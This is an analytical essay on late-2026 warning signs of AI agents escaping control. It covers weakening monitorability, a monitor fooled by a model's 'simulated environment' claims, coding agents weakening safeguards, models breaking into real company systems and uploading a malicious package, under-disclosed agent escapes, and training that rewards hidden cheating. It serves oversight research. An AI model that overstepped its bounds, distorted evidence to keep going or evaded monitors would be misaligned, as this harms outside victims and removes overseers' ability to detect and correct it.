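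Most of this dependence could exist simply because the agents are useful. Hospitals depend on electricity, but that doesn't mean the power company has captured them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that humans are still central to AI development, and that people set the priorities and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The pause shows that the company could still say no, but it covered only one kind of training. Asking researchers to work without agents would be a much harder test.

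### Monitors that see less

A monitor here is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working through a problem), or both. If monitors catch a shrinking share of misconduct, the developer is in a somewhat similar position to Haiti's police, who lost officers year after year while the gangs grew stronger, though this comparison is again an inference.

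The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some have weakened faster than they expected. Models can do harder work without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what they do write. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, notes that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

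Opinion on monitoring models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), has shifted quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over this reasoning as reassuring. By September, Kahn reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

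A more capable model may need fewer written steps, as a good mathematician skips lines that a student has to write down. AISI's testers also told the models to leave things out of their reasoning, and the results do not show how often models do so in ordinary use. These are good reasons not to infer that models are deliberately hiding their reasoning. The omissions are still a concern, because a monitor that cannot follow what a model is doing will miss deliberate misconduct as easily as skipped arithmetic.

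A monitor can also misjudge a model's behaviour even when it has the full record. When Anthropic ran one of its own monitors over the record of a serious incident involving Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. It was misled by the model's repeated written claims that its surroundings were simulated. With the model's written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic says it will make its monitoring more robust to this. In a more direct threat to oversight, two internal coding agents at OpenAI weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an EconoTimes report on an OpenAI incident report of 20 October.

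### Models that entered real systems

The clearest observable sign, which several models showed in 2026, is doing something their operators did not permit, in a place the operators did not intend them to reach.

Anthropic's assessment, published in September, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

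The models differed in how they reacted to the evidence around them:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software, from which 15 systems installed it. It kept insisting that everything was simulated.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised that this was wrong.
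- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. Its researchers have since rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has changed its view and now says the incidents happened partly because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

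Anthropic also found that each incident involved a single model working without help from other agents. It found no aim beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what the models had done, whereas Escobar and the leaders of Viv Ansanm had purposes of their own. These findings are Anthropic's judgement of its own product. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff.

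The incidents have a fairly strong innocent explanation. People had instructed the models to attack something, told them nothing was real, and removed the safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if its partner's test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. But this explanation does not cover a model that knows its target is real, or one that continues as evidence mounts that the target is real.

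Other organisations had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe cases that Meta and Google confirmed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own tests, in which agents deliberately given internet access took sustained action against real people. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

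Krueger (2026) argued in March, in *Rogue AI is already here*, that three incidents in three weeks formed a pattern. In one, a Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which would be the closest thing yet to criminal income. However, three incidents cannot establish a rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident during those weeks.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that belonged to the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. But that rate is too low for abnormal conditions. In a simulated test where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. An automated tester was actively provoking the models, so these rates are probably too high for normal conditions.

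### Slow disclosure and slower law

Haiti's gangs expanded while the country waited for foreign police. Outsiders can measure similar delays in the response to AI incidents: how long a developer takes to notice an incident, how long it then takes to tell anyone, and how long governments take to respond.

Anthropic's fourth case took the longest to notice. The incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's earlier search missed a set of records, and it found the incident only in August, while assembling records for METR. It disclosed the incident in September. Most of the delay came from the incomplete search, which is worrying in a different way from a decision to keep quiet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

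California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. Kahn reports that OpenAI had also not disclosed an incident in which another swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page. Yet the company could act fast internally. On 20 July, it shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

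Legislators have been much slower. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three major proposals in the US Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026, and most measures in one would take another 18 months to start. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

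Some delay in legislating is reasonable. Anthropic says it made overly strong claims in July because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and a careful investigation then overturned them. A law written in the week after the Hugging Face attack might have had similar faults. A year of debate is acceptable if models change little in that time, but the delay is worrying because two of the measures AISI tracks were reassuring early in 2026 and much less so by the end of the year.

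### Why fewer incidents need not mean less risk

The number of incidents people see is the number that happen multiplied by the share that is detected. If visible incidents fall sharply in 2027, developers would naturally take this as success. They might be right, but the fall could also mean that a smaller share of incidents is being detected.

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agents break rules 100 times a month and its monitors catch 80 of those cases. The company then penalises every case it catches. A few months later, the agents break rules 90 times a month, but the monitors catch only 36 cases. Recorded misconduct has fallen by 55 percent, but actual misconduct has fallen by only 10 percent, and undetected cases have risen from 20 to 54 a month.

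Conditional repression can likewise move traffickers from fighting to hiding. Applying Lessing's theory to AI is an inference, and the mechanism is different. A trafficker decides to keep his gun at home because of the police, but training can produce concealment without any such decision, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If clumsy cheating is penalised and well-hidden cheating still earns the full reward, training favours the hidden kind. Vaid cites earlier experiments which found that penalising misconduct can teach models to conceal it.

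The comparison also fails in a way that makes AI harder to judge. When Rio's traffickers put their guns away, fewer people died, which was most of what the police wanted. If a model keeps breaking rules where nobody can see, its developer still has the same problem but has lost evidence of it.

Better searching can produce the opposite error. Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four because it checked more records, not because its models got worse in August. A company that searches thoroughly will look worse than one that searches little, much as drug seizures in Guinea-Bissau fell when the police stopped looking.

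Developers can learn more from a test that plays no part in training, since training has not directly taught the model to pass it. Anthropic used one to score how much models distort evidence in their own favour, from 1 (best) to 10. A half-trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2. Anthropic continued training that version in two ways. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version with more exercises in accepting limits averaged about 2.8. This is better evidence of improvement than a month without reported incidents would be, though Anthropic warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

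Those exercises also suggest a way round the problem, because they reward a model for stopping honestly when it cannot do a task, instead of only penalising it for cheating. Lessing's remedy for cartel violence likewise depends on giving peaceful traffickers something to gain. The parallel is an inference, but both cases suggest that punishment works better when good behaviour is also rewarded.

### When a sign should lead to action

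An ambiguous sign can still justify a cheap precaution. If a response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* when the danger is real, it is worth taking once the probability of real danger exceeds *C*/*L*. For example, a hypothetical pause that costs $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion disaster is worthwhile if that probability is above 1 percent. In practice, *L* is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Because the threshold depends on both *C* and *L*, no single threshold suits every response.

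The thresholds in this table are inferences from the evidence above, not established standards:

| Sign | Threshold for acting | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in misconduct | Several agents break a rule together outside an experiment | Cut the agents' shared records and messages until people have checked them | Slower teamwork for days |
| Overseers' dependence | Staff cannot keep safety checks going for a week without the model | Train people and keep a second system ready | Wages and duplicated work |
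| Weakening oversight | Monitors miss more than one in ten serious violations that testers plant | Keep the model away from work whose effects nobody can undo | Delayed products and lost sales |
| Action outside permitted bounds | One confirmed entry into a real outside system | Pause that type of test or training and search past records | Weeks of lost research |
| Slow response | An incident stays unnoticed for more than a month | Bring in outside auditors and set a legal deadline for reporting | Paperwork, and early reports that need correcting |

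The threshold for dependence should be low because the precaution is useful anyway. A company could test itself by switching off its agents for a day and seeing which safety checks stop. The threshold for cooperation excludes laboratory results like Vaid's because researchers set out to produce them. A single break-in is enough for the fourth sign because it harms somebody outside the company, regardless of why the model did it.

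The pauses of 2026 give some idea of the downsides of pausing. AISI stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident and resumed most of its testing about two months later. AISI's job is to find dangers, and a dangerous model might go untested during such a pause. Frequent false alarms would also make staff slower to support later pauses.

Restricting a model may disrupt a developer's work less than it appears to. In August, OpenAI confined its model Astra to more secure systems because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The restriction would therefore have wasted little hardware if the alarm was false, but even if it was real, most of the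 computing power was still going into training and experiments on other models.
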